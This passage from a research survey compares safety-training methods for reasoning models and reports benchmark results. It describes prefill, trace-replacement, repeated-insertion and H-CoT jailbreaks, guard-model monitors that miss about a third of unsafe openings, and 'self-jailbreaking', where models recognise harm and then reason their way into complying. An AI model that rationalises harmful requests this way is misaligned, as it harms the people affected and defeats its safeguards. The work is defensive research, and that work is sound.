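Longer openings mostly gave better safety up to 500 words, which is already very long compared with the 14-billion-parameter model's own traces on StrongREJECT, which averaged about 260 tokens after training. At 700 words the model became noticeably less helpful and its WildJailbreak score dropped, although its Fortress score was the highest of any length. Small differences in this table deserve little weight, because the rows for the two standard settings, openings on half the prompts and openings of 500 words, differ by more than 4 points on WildJailbreak. If both runs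 kept the other settings at their standard values, they had the same settings and that gap is mostly chance.

### Replaced traces and repeated resets

In the standard prefill test, an attacker controls only the beginning of the reasoning trace, and the model can still think afterwards. Peng and colleagues also tested two harsher attacks using the StrongREJECT benchmark.

One attack replaces the model's entire reasoning trace and closes it, so the model has to go straight to the answer. The DAPO versions of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models gave safe answers 70.29% and 73.48% of the time, compared with 98.08% and 96.49% for the RECAP versions. For the smaller model, that is about 93 unsafe answers with DAPO and 6 with RECAP.

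This result is a little surprising, because RECAP is meant to teach a model to correct its reasoning, and here the model couldn't add any reasoning of its own. The DAPO-trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 9 points lower than on the ordinary prefill test, but the RECAP-trained one scored less than 1 point lower. RECAP seems to have made the answer itself less dependent on the trace before it. Whether the written correction also helps is a separate question.

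The other attack repeatedly inserts the same harmful opening. The attacker places it at the start of the trace and lets the model finish its reasoning and answer. The attacker then adds a short linking text and the opening again, and the model has to continue from there. The table gives safety scores by the number of insertions.

| Training | Once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 79.23 | 70.29 | 69.65 |
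| RECAP | 98.72 | 98.08 | 97.44 |

Most of the DAPO model's decline in safety came with the second insertion. The RECAP model went from 4 unsafe answers to 8 over the three rounds, but these counts are too small to show whether further rounds would make it less safe.

Peng and colleagues call both attacks adaptive because they designed them to bypass the model's habit of correcting itself. But neither attack adjusts its text to the target model. In the reset attack, for example, the openings come from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as in the diagnostic. The adaptive GCG attack on the reset token was more demanding in this respect because it searched for text that defeated the specific model. A similar search might well work better against a RECAP-trained model than reasoning taken from another model.

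### Does it only train for its own test?

On its own, the rise from 79% to 99% on prefilled requests would show little more than that the training worked as intended, since a model trained on harmful openings should do well on a test made of them. Peng and colleagues took the test openings from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the training openings from a 7-billion-parameter one, but both models belong to the same distilled family and probably reason in much the same style.

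The results without prefills answer most of this objection. WildJailbreak and Fortress insert nothing into the trace, so any bad reasoning there is the model's own. RECAP led DAPO by 12 to 18 points on these benchmarks across the two models. Neither benchmark supplied training prompts. The harmful requests in training came from BeaverTails, and nearly all the misleading reasoning attached to them started from a request with no elaborate disguise, whereas the jailbreak tests used role-play and concealed intent.

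DAPO and RECAP used the same training prompts for both the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. In the example that Peng and colleagues print, a prompt from Fortress asks for 3D-printing files and hides the name of a gun part in unusual characters. The DAPO-trained model deciphered the hidden words and kept looking for designs. The RECAP-trained model also worked out roughly what they meant, but then noted that such files could be illegal and moved towards refusing. If it had merely become more suspicious, one would expect it to have refused by reflex at the start.

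GPT-4o's count of such moments supports the same conclusion. On WildJailbreak, the 14-billion-parameter model revised or questioned its own reasoning in 74% of traces after RECAP and 44% after DAPO. With a harmful prefill, the figures were 83% and 60%. The training therefore changed how the model reasons about prompts that have no prefill, though more frequent reflection doesn't prove that the reflection produces the safe answer.

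A model might also pass the prefill test by detecting where someone else's text stops and objecting there. Such objections should nearly always come at the start of the model's own reasoning. To check, the team located the first sign of reflection in each trace, counting from the end of the supplied opening. It fell in the first quarter of the model's reasoning in 31% of cases, the second in 32%, the third in 25% and the last in 12%. However, these traces are short, averaging about 200 tokens for the 14-billion-parameter model, so even the second quarter begins only a few sentences after the supplied opening ends.

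RECAP's protection carries over only partly to new attacks. Zhou and colleagues tested their two RECAP-trained models against H-CoT, a jailbreak that targets a model's reasoning. The share of safe answers rose from 16% before training to 50% on one model and 56% on the other.

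## Self-ReSET: learning from the model's own unsafe reasoning

AdvChain trains a model to correct mistakes that a teacher model invented, and RECAP trains it to continue from misleading reasoning that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote before training began. The model in training might never make either kind of mistake. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed set of bad reasoning covers only a small part of what can go wrong, and that it resembles the model's real errors less and less as the model learns. Their method, Self-ReSET (released in May 2026), collects the openings of the model's own unsafe reasoning during training and starts new attempts from them.

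The objection applies more strongly to AdvChain, which trains the model to copy both the mistake and the correction. RECAP takes only the opening from another source. The model writes everything the update trains it to produce, which is why Zhou and colleagues call RECAP on-policy.

### Fixed corrections in mathematics

Researchers at Google DeepMind had already found evidence for the objection in mathematics. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each problem in the MATH benchmark. Between attempts, they told the model that its solution might contain an error. The model got 52.6% of the problems right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It had changed wrong answers to right ones on 4.6% of the problems and right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

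The team then fine-tuned the model on pairs of its own solutions, a wrong one followed by a right one. Second attempts now beat first attempts by 1.8 points, mostly because the model had learned to leave correct answers alone. To see why it fixed so few wrong answers, the team measured its corrections throughout training on two sets of first attempts. The model got better at correcting attempts the original model had written, even slightly on new problems, but much worse at correcting those it wrote itself during training. The errors in the training data came from the model before fine-tuning, so even a model's own errors can stop matching the ones it makes as training changes it.

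Programming tests showed a similar contrast. After the same kind of fine-tuning, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, up from 47.3%. But on a different benchmark, revising its own programs lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. When trained with SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' reinforcement learning method, the model repaired about as many of the other model's programs (60.6%), but revising its own raised its accuracy by 12.2 points.

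Practising on its own errors was not enough to teach a model to correct them. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts improved both but didn't widen the gap between them, because a model can earn the full reward by getting the first attempt right and then changing nothing. SCoRe counters this by first training the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then trains both, with a bonus proportional to the second attempt's reward minus the first's. In mathematics, this gave an accuracy of 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. RECAP and Self-ReSET avoid the problem more simply by starting the model from a harmful opening, so it can't earn the reward by never making the mistake.

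Training on a fixed set of errors, rather than the model's own, can still help. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trained seven models on the same 8,416 examples of a wrong step followed by a correction. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks rose in all 14 cases, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. In 11 of the 14, the method beat training models only to prefer right steps to wrong ones, usually by less than a point, though it included a second stage of training that may account for some of the advantage. The gains are small but consistent, so the objection to fixed errors is that models learn less from them than from their own.

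### How Self-ReSET works

The method adds a monitor and a memory to DAPO:

1. Sample 16 attempts at each of 64 prompts.
2. Run a guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, over each reasoning trace. It labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe, judging only the text up to that point. Self-ReSET counts "controversial" as unsafe.
3. Treat the trace as a failure if two consecutive tokens get unsafe labels, since a single one may be noise.
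4. Cut the failed trace at its first unsafe label.
5. Store the prompt and this opening in a buffer with room for 256. When the buffer is full, the oldest entry drops out to make room for the newest.
6. Fill the next batch from the buffer, and use ordinary prompts only when the buffer is empty.
7. Have the model continue from each opening, score the final answers and update the model.

The guard can label a trace as the model generates it. In these experiments, the guard ran after the model had finished each trace, which gives the same labels.

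The reward R depends only on the request and the final answer:

- R = 1 if the request is harmful and the answer is safe
- R = 1 if the request is harmless and the answer is safe and not a refusal
- R = 0 otherwise

As in RECAP, the update covers only what the model writes after the opening. An opening provides no training signal if all 16 attempts recover from it or if none do. Ending the opening at the first unsafe label helps avoid the second case, because some attempts can still recover before the model has fully committed to the harmful plan.

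The buffer takes openings only from attempts that began with an ordinary prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues exclude replayed attempts to keep errors from accumulating in a feedback loop. A replayed trace already contains the unsafe opening, so the guard would flag it at the same place however well the model recovered. The method would store the same opening again, up to 16 times per replay. Because the buffer has priority over ordinary prompts, the model could keep training on a few old mistakes indefinitely.

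Self-ReSET trains the model on harmful openings less often as the model gets safer, whereas RECAP keeps their share fixed. If the guard flags a fifth of the 512 attempts at the harmful half of a batch, and the method stores an opening from each, it has about 100 openings, enough for the next batch and part of another. If the guard flags only 2%, the method has about 10 openings, and ordinary prompts fill the rest of the next batch.

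Unlike RECAP, Self-ReSET has no over-cautious openings. The guard checks only for harm, so a trace that ends in a needless refusal never enters the buffer. Only the reward on harmless requests discourages over-refusal.

### Gains over outcome-only reinforcement learning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model and Qwen3-8B. They used 3,000 plainly worded prompts from STAR-1 and WildJailbreak's training data, half harmful and half harmless. A typical run took about 150 hours of computing on H100 chips. The main baseline was DAPO, trained on the same prompts with the same reward. DAPO made six passes through the data and Self-ReSET made three, but the number of updates may have been roughly equal because Self-ReSET's replay adds extra steps.

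The Qwen guard models supplied the training signals, and different models, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o, judged the results. The table's first six rows show safety scores, the XSTest row shows the share of harmless prompts that the model didn't refuse, and the last two rows show mathematics accuracy. For the Jailbreak-R1 row, an attack model rewrote StrongREJECT's requests as jailbreaks.

| Test | Qwen 7B, DAPO | Qwen 7B, Self-ReSET | Llama 8B, DAPO | Llama 8B, Self-ReSET | Qwen3-8B, DAPO | Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET |
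|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 86.1 | 85.1 | 97.3 | 98.4 | 89.0 | 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 91.3 | 87.8 | 94.6 | 82.8 | 95.1 |
| SafeUnlearning | 81.3 | 95.6 | 88.2 | 97.3 | 89.8 | 98.0 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 81.4 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 98.1 | 91.1 | 97.4 |
| Fortress | 66.4 | 82.4 | 74.2 | 87.7 | 62.7 | 77.2 |
| XSTest, harmless | 95.2 | 96.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
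| MATH-500 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 50.2 | 52.9 | 46.5 | 47.1 | 60.0 | 62.3 |

Self-ReSET and DAPO mostly score about the same on direct requests, although Self-ReSET scores 9 points higher for Qwen3-8B on HarmBench. Self-ReSET does better on jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, it gave less than half as many unsafe answers as DAPO for every model, and less than a third as many for the two Qwen models. Some of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak, though without the disguises used in the test. Self-ReSET also scored 3 to 16 points higher than DAPO on the other three jailbreak sets, so the shared source can't fully explain its advantage.

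Before training, the three models scored 48%, 49% and 56% on WildJailbreak. DAPO alone accounted for about half of the distilled Qwen model's total improvement, two thirds of Qwen3-8B's and 85% of the distilled Llama model's.

Over-refusal barely changed. The two distilled models refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts than before training, while Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose by 2.4 percentage points. XSTest was the only over-refusal test, and its prompts are short and simple, so the results don't show how the models treat harmless requests that look like elaborate jailbreaks.

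Self-ReSET did not harm the models' performance in mathematics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to recover also improves reasoning in general, because the models scored 1 to 3 points higher on AIME 2024 after training. But on AIME 2025, two of the three models scored slightly lower after training and the third gained 0.4 points, so chance could easily explain the 2024 gains.

In tests with smaller sets of training prompts, Self-ReSET reached higher safety than DAPO with fewer prompts, and improved faster. This helps when prompts are scarce, but it doesn't necessarily save computation, because the model makes another 16 attempts from each stored opening.

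### The measured recovery rate

To test whether the models had learned to recover, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues collected the traces that the guard flagged on WildJailbreak and Fortress and calculated

recovery rate = flagged traces followed by a safe final answer / all flagged traces

Self-ReSET's rate was well above those of the untrained models and the other reinforcement learning methods.

This is a rate per trace, unlike the chance per step in the earlier formula, and it doesn't require the trace to return to safety. Zhou and colleagues' measurements suggest this second difference matters. They counted a trace as safe if at least one sentence recognised the harm and acted on it, or if a guard model judged the whole trace safe. With a harmful prefill on StrongREJECT, Google's Gemma 4 8B gave safe answers 97% of the time, but only 52% of its traces contained a sentence that recognised the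 harm and acted on it. In at least a third of its responses, a safe answer followed reasoning that met neither condition. Under Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' formula, such a response would count as a recovery whenever their guard flagged the trace.

Each model is also scored on a different set of traces, its own flagged ones, and a safer model may have fewer and milder ones. Using the training guard to select them may further inflate Self-ReSET's results, because it limits the test to the kinds of failure that Self-ReSET was trained on. Harm that the guard misses doesn't affect any model's score.

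#### Starting from the same unsafe openings

A second experiment avoids some of these problems. The team took unsafe traces that each model had written for WildJailbreak prompts, cut them at several lengths and had the models continue them. Judging by the scores, every version of a model continued the same set of openings, between 106 and 131 depending on the model. The table gives the percentage of safe answers and includes the team's reproduction of RECAP.

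| Model | Length of opening | Untrained | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 50 tokens | 13.7 | 31.3 | 38.9 | 74.8 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 500 tokens | 8.4 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 45.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | full trace | 8.4 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 39.7 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50 tokens | 17.9 | 52.8 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 500 tokens | 9.8 | 22.0 | 45.5 | 65.0 |
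| Distilled Llama 8B | full trace | 13.0 | 22.0 | 40.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 tokens | 7.5 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 500 tokens | 6.6 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | full trace | 2.8 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Self-ReSET scores highest in every row, usually by a wide margin. The team describes its recovery as stable at every depth, which is true of Qwen3-8B but not of the distilled Qwen model, whose score falls from 75% to 40%. One likely reason is that Self-ReSET always cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe label, so the model seldom practises recovering from far beyond that point.

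### Whether it matters whose errors they are

These results seem to confirm that a model learns best from its own errors, but RECAP's results on one model complicate that reading. RECAP takes its harmful openings from the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, so when it trains that same model, it uses the model's own errors, frozen before training. If borrowing errors from another model were the main problem, RECAP should have worked best here. Instead, with the shortest openings, it beat DAPO by 8 points on the distilled Qwen model and by 20 on the distilled Llama model, for which the errors were borrowed. On WildJailbreak, Self-ReSET's lead over RECAP was also about as large on the distilled Qwen model as on Qwen3-8B.

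Much of the difference must come from something other than whether the unsafe reasoning is the model's own. Self-ReSET trains on the model's current errors, which Kumar and colleagues' results suggest is important. It also cuts each trace where the harm begins, while RECAP always uses long openings. Finally, it returns to prompts the model has just failed on, which gives the model extra practice on difficult requests regardless of what the opening contains.

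The reproduction may also understate how well RECAP works. Peng and colleagues had not released their code, so the team rebuilt the method using Self-ReSET's yes-or-no reward. RECAP had done worse on jailbreaks with that kind of reward in Peng and colleagues' own tests.

Two further runs would help separate these explanations, one with Self-ReSET's buffer frozen after the first few batches and one with the buffer filled with another model's openings, cut by the same guard. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report neither. The closest evidence on refreshing the openings comes from mathematics, where Kim and colleagues trained a model on the openings of its own wrong solutions until progress stalled. They then collected new failures from the improved model, and a second round of training brought further gains. Exactly where they cut each solution made little difference. Cutting every wrong solution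 at a quarter, half or three quarters of its length gave average accuracies of 43.9% to 44.3%, compared with 44.5% when they chose the cut for each problem.

The chat models of Sel, Keshava and colleagues also provide some support, since they handled plain harmful requests much better after practising on live errors. Together, these experiments suggest that training on current errors works better than training on old ones. They provide weaker evidence that training a model on another model's errors works less well than training it on its own, when both sets of errors are equally recent and equally hard to recover from.

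### Harm that is hard to notice

In most of these tests, the unsafe reasoning is fairly obvious once someone looks for it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also used H-CoT, a jailbreak that supplies reasoning whose harmful purpose emerges gradually from steps that look responsible. They tested the two distilled models with the version aimed at DeepSeek-R1.

| Safe answers from | Untrained | STAR-1 | SafeChain | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
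|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 37.0% |

Self-ReSET does far better than the other methods, but it still fails on more than three quarters of the prompts with one model and on 63% with the other. The STAR-1 versions of the same two models answered 98% and almost 100% of StrongREJECT's direct requests safely, so success on direct requests barely predicts success against this attack. How hard the attack is to resist may depend on the set-up, since RECAP did much better against H-CoT in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

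A model must recognise a mistake before it can correct it, and here the model seems to fail at recognising its mistakes. Improving its ability to tell when it needs to recover may help more than giving it further practice at recovering.

### What the guard misses

During training, Self-ReSET relies on its guard to detect unsafe reasoning, but the guard often misses it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the guard on 2,935 openings from WildJailbreak traces, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. When the guard flagged an opening, it was right 94.2% of the time. Its overall accuracy was only 65.7%, because it missed 904 unsafe openings and wrongly flagged 104 safe ones.

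These figures imply that about 2,590 of the openings were unsafe and that the guard missed 35% of them. Self-ReSET never stores or replays the openings the guard missed. The ordinary reward still penalises those that lead to an unsafe answer, but the model gets no special practice at recovering from them. If the guard is more likely to miss subtle harm, that would help explain the low H-CoT scores.

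The team accepts the misses to keep the buffer clean, but the buffer may not stay clean. Only about 340 of the test openings were safe, and the guard flagged roughly 30% of those. Its precision was therefore high largely because nearly nine in ten openings were unsafe. As a model improves, unsafe traces become rare, and false alarms could make up a growing share of the buffer. The safe openings in this test may have been unusually borderline, in which case the problem would be smaller in practice. Many false alarms would also do little damage, because DAPO discards an opening from which every attempt succeeds.

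Sel, Keshava and colleagues' experiments suggest that this kind of training can tolerate a less accurate critic. When they repeated their reinforcement learning with a critic that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, attack success on plain harmful requests rose only from 1–2% to 2–4%. The success rate of attacks that inserted harmful text hardly changed. This result may not hold for Self-ReSET, whose guard was less accurate on harder material. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the guard with a detector that reads the trained model's internal activity and is fitted to that model's own unsafe states.

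### Other on-policy methods from 2026

Other groups have trained on a model's own attempts without storing any failures. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The copy sees an extra safety instruction that the model in training doesn't. The model writes an attempt, and training moves its predictions at every token towards the copy's. If an attempt turns harmful, the copy's predictions favour turning back, so the model gets a correction at the point of the mistake instead of one reward at the end. Nobody supplies harmful steps, so the model trains on them only when its own attempts contain them.

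The team chose the instruction by measuring how often it turned the copy's unsafe answers into safe ones. They compared their method, OPSA, with ThinkSafe, which trains a model on fixed safe traces that the model wrote earlier under a similar instruction. Both methods used the same source of prompts. Averaged over five models, OPSA scored 4.0 points higher on a combined measure of safety and over-refusal and 3.0 points higher on reasoning. It also made all five models more resistant to prefills than ThinkSafe did. In the 8-billion-parameter distilled model, for example, the attack success rate was 0.4% with OPSA and 8.2% with ThinkSafe. OPSA did worse against PAIR's rewritten prompts on three of the five models. Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to on-policy training, but OPSA also provides a more detailed training signal and includes the model's own harmful attempts in training, whereas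 ThinkSafe uses only safe text.

The safety-instructed copy is useful as a teacher only while it can still rescue the model's attempt. DAgger likewise depends on an expert that can get back on course. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the copy reaches a safe ending when it takes over after a given number of tokens. Early in training, the rate falls sharply as the model's unsafe opening gets longer. The method therefore starts with attempts of at most 128 tokens and allows longer ones only when the copy can rescue at least 75% of them.

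In a test on Qwen3-1.7B, average safety was 84.2% with a fixed limit of 128 tokens, 82.8% with 1,024 and 86.1% with the adjustable limit. The differences are small, but they suggest that more exposure to a model's own harmful reasoning isn't always better. The full method, which also ignores tokens unrelated to safety, raised the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's average safety to 96.1%, compared with 85.4% for GRPO. Its over-refusal rate was also higher, at 14.6% compared with 8.2%. Liu and colleagues did not test Self-ReSET, so it's unclear whether replaying failures has any benefit beyond that of correcting them token by token.

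SARA, a method from Zhou and colleagues, keeps RECAP's misleading openings. RECAP and Self-ReSET reward only the final answer, but SARA also rewards the model for recognising the harm in its trace and acting on that recognition.

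## Methods that reach safety without training on harmful steps

Reasoning models can usually recognize a harmful request, even when they go on to help with it. They may therefore not need recovery training, which gives them practice at leaving a harmful line of reasoning. Training on examples without harmful steps may be enough to make them use this ability, or a reminder at answer time may work without any training.

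### Recognising harm and helping anyway

Yong and Bach (2025), in *SELF-JAILBREAKING*, tested nine reasoning models trained on mathematics, science or code. The models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of the undisguised requests from StrongREJECT, compared with under 5% for the models they were trained from. One, s1.1, was trained on only 1,000 science problems and puzzles.

In 20% to 60% of the failures, the model's reasoning had explained away the harm. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, almost the same name Mao and colleagues gave to what they saw on jailbreak prompts. In over 85% of these cases, the model had correctly recognised in its trace that the request was harmful or illegal. Phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical"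 often appeared in these arguments but were absent from s1.1's training data.

When Yong and Bach asked the models to label the same requests as safe or unsafe, they answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This is weak evidence that the models can tell harmful requests from safe ones, because every request was harmful and a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a measure that also counts false alarms. Seven reasoning models detected harmful intent almost perfectly, about as well as six ordinary chat models, but only the reasoning models gave harmful answers at a high rate.

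Telling a model to check for harm first didn't always stop it from complying with harmful requests. In et al. give an example in which a model with this instruction was asked to write a sexist email about a colleague. It reasoned that doing so would be unethical and illegal, then wrote the email because the user had asked for it.

Yong and Bach also compared the internal activity of s1.1's 7-billion-parameter version under opposite instructions. They found one pattern that tracks willingness to comply and another that tracks how harmful a request seems. In 102 hand-checked cases, the self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance pattern by 3.1 on their scale and lowered the harmfulness pattern by 2.9. Both barely changed when the model wrote a different sentence at the same point. When the researchers strengthened the harmfulness pattern just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model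 refused more often.

So the model starts with the relevant knowledge, but its own reasoning can weaken that knowledge's effect. These experiments used obviously harmful requests. Models trained on STAR-1's clean traces failed at least 99% of the time against H-CoT, where the harm emerges gradually, and it is much less clear that they recognised anything wrong.

### Fifty safe examples

To prevent self-jailbreaking, Yong and Bach mixed 50 random examples from STAR-1 into s1.1's 1,000 problems and retrained the original chat model on the mixture. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80% to 5%, with no loss of accuracy on GPQA or MATH-500. For a Llama model trained the same way, they fell from 82% to 8%. The chat models already refused harmful requests before this training, so the 50 examples may have preserved existing safety more than they created it.

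After training, about 37% of the s1.1 model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, in which it reasoned toward compliance before refusing. This is some of the best evidence for refusal-only training, because the model recovered from its own harmful reasoning even though its training examples contained none.

The models handled jailbreaks less well. On WildJailbreak, 20% of the s1.1 model's answers and 25% of the Llama model's were still harmful. Training on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples lowered the Llama model's rate only to 21%, and Yong and Bach conclude that safety data needs adversarial prompts as well as plain ones. Adding such prompts would not put harmful steps in the reasoning traces.

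Yong and Bach also list WildJailbreak results of 11% for RECAP and 27% for DAPO. Both figures match those Peng and colleagues published for a different Llama-based model, scored by a different judge, so they don't show how much recovery training would have added here.

### A fixed place for the safety check

In and colleagues blame the order in which reasoning models think. Training on mathematics and code teaches them to restate the problem and then solve it, which leaves no point at which to decide whether they should. Their method, AltTrain, inserts that decision. They took about 900 harmful and 100 harmless prompts at random from SafeChain and built each trace in three parts:

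1. The first sentence of DeepSeek-R1's own trace, which restates the request.
2. One sentence from GPT-4o that judges whether the request is harmful and gives a reason.
3. For a harmful request, a fixed sentence saying that no further consideration is necessary. For a harmless one, the rest of R1's trace and its answer.

Supervised fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples takes about an hour on one graphics card. The table shows results for three distilled models. The first column of figures is the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, averaged over six tests, four of which are jailbreak attacks.

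| Model and training | Compliance, six tests | Compliance, WildJailbreak | XSTest over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 82.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 21.3% | 52.4% | 30.0% | 71.2% |
| 7B, AltTrain | 14.3% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 69.5% |
| 8B, none | 83.5% | 90.8% | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| 8B, STAR-1 | 17.6% | 42.0% | 21.2% | 56.0% |
| 8B, AltTrain | 4.8% | 21.2% | 14.0% | 59.8% |
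| 32B, none | 82.5% | 91.6% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| 32B, STAR-1 | 22.6% | 52.3% | 9.6% | 79.5% |
| 32B, AltTrain | 3.7% | 13.2% | 11.2% | 78.0% |

AltTrain made all three models safer than STAR-1 did, using the same number of examples but much shorter ones. The explicit judgment accounts for part of the safety gain. Without it, average compliance rose from 14% to 32% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 5% to 16% on the 8-billion-parameter one.

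Over-refusal is the main weakness, and it depends heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless training examples. With no harmless examples, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models refused 84% to 85% of XSTest's harmless prompts. With 500 harmless examples out of 1,000, they refused 2% or less but complied with about 73% of harmful requests, close to the rate without safety training. One likely reason is that harmless examples keep R1's full trace while harmful ones are only a few sentences long, so harmless examples supply most of the tokens even when the two are equal in number.

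More data helped a great deal. With 3,000 examples, both models refused only 2.4% of the harmless prompts, and they complied with an average of 10% and 5% of harmful requests, respectively. If this result holds elsewhere, clean data can match the low over-refusal of AdvChain and RECAP, one of their main advantages over STAR-1.

### ThinkSafe: the model writes its own refusals

AltTrain still relies on R1 and GPT-4o for its text. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) instead generate the text with a frozen copy of the model being trained. Before each harmful request, they add an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The copy then writes a reasoning trace and a refusal. It answers harmless requests without the instruction. They discard any response that Llama-Guard classifies as unsafe and train the model on the rest, with the instruction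 removed.

The argument for this is that it changes the model as little as possible. Let p be the model's own distribution over responses to a prompt, α the chance that the guard accepts one of them, and p⁺ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any distribution r that contains only accepted responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the training targets are from what the model would write unaided. The first term is the divergence that any safe targets must have. If the guard accepts one response in five, it is log 5, or about 1.6. The second term is zero only if the targets are the model's own accepted responses, so a teacher with a different style adds to the divergence. The instruction adds some too, because it changes which safe responses the model writes. Lee and colleagues therefore prove only that, under certain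 conditions, ThinkSafe stays closer to the original model than a teacher's data does. Staying close protects existing abilities but doesn't guarantee safety.

The instruction is necessary in practice. Lee and colleagues tried SafeChain's filter, which keeps a prompt only if all five sampled responses are safe, on responses that the model wrote without the instruction. A prompt that the model answers safely 60% of the time passes this filter only 8% of the time. Training on the filtered data raised Qwen3-8B's safety average from 19.6% to 21.3%, while ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5%. This average is the mean of the model's harmful-answer rates on three tests and its over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better.

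| Model and training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | XSTest over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, SafeChain | 39.0% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 | 1.3% | 29.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 0.3% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 78.4% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, none | 63.6% | 53.2% | 1.2% | 69.2% |
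| Distilled Qwen 7B, STAR-1 | 47.9% | 48.8% | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, ThinkSafe | 41.9% | 35.4% | 0.4% | 69.6% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, none | 54.0% | 49.7% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, STAR-1 | 3.5% | 17.6% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, ThinkSafe | 26.5% | 21.2% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's harmful answers to jailbreaks by four fifths, with almost no over-refusal. Training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain's traces, which came from another model, made it far less safe on direct requests. This suggests that a teacher model's "safe" reasoning can undo a model's existing safety.

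The distilled models improved much less, and on Llama, STAR-1 was clearly safer. Lee and colleagues say their method assumes the model has kept safety knowledge from earlier training. The distilled models may have less of it, which limits the argument that the knowledge is already there.

The training method may also have affected the results. Lee and colleagues trained all their models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Their STAR-1 version of the distilled Qwen model gave harmful answers to 48% of StrongREJECT's requests, whereas four other groups measured rates between 1% and 9%. LoRA probably made STAR-1 less effective, and it may have done the same to ThinkSafe.

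Lee and colleagues used only Qwen3-0.6B to compare ThinkSafe with online training, in which the model keeps producing new attempts. GRPO here is reinforcement learning based only on outcomes. The self-distillation method corrects each token of the model's attempts, much as OPSA does. A lower safety average is better.

| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Safety average | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
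| None | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a penalty for drifting on harmless requests | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

On this small model, training on text written once by a frozen copy of the model worked better than GRPO, which exposes the model to its own unsafe attempts, and took about a seventh of the time. Self-distillation scored slightly better than plain ThinkSafe. In Fu and colleagues' tests on five models, OPSA beat ThinkSafe by a wider margin.

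Other experiments by Lee and colleagues support the idea that the safety tax, the reasoning accuracy lost in safety training, is larger when the training text is less familiar to the model. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on refusals that a distilled model of similar size had written under the same instruction. Removing the reasoning from ThinkSafe's own refusals also hurt safety, raising the distilled Qwen model's average score from 29.5% to 44.4% (lower is safer).

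### Training a character or a way of thinking

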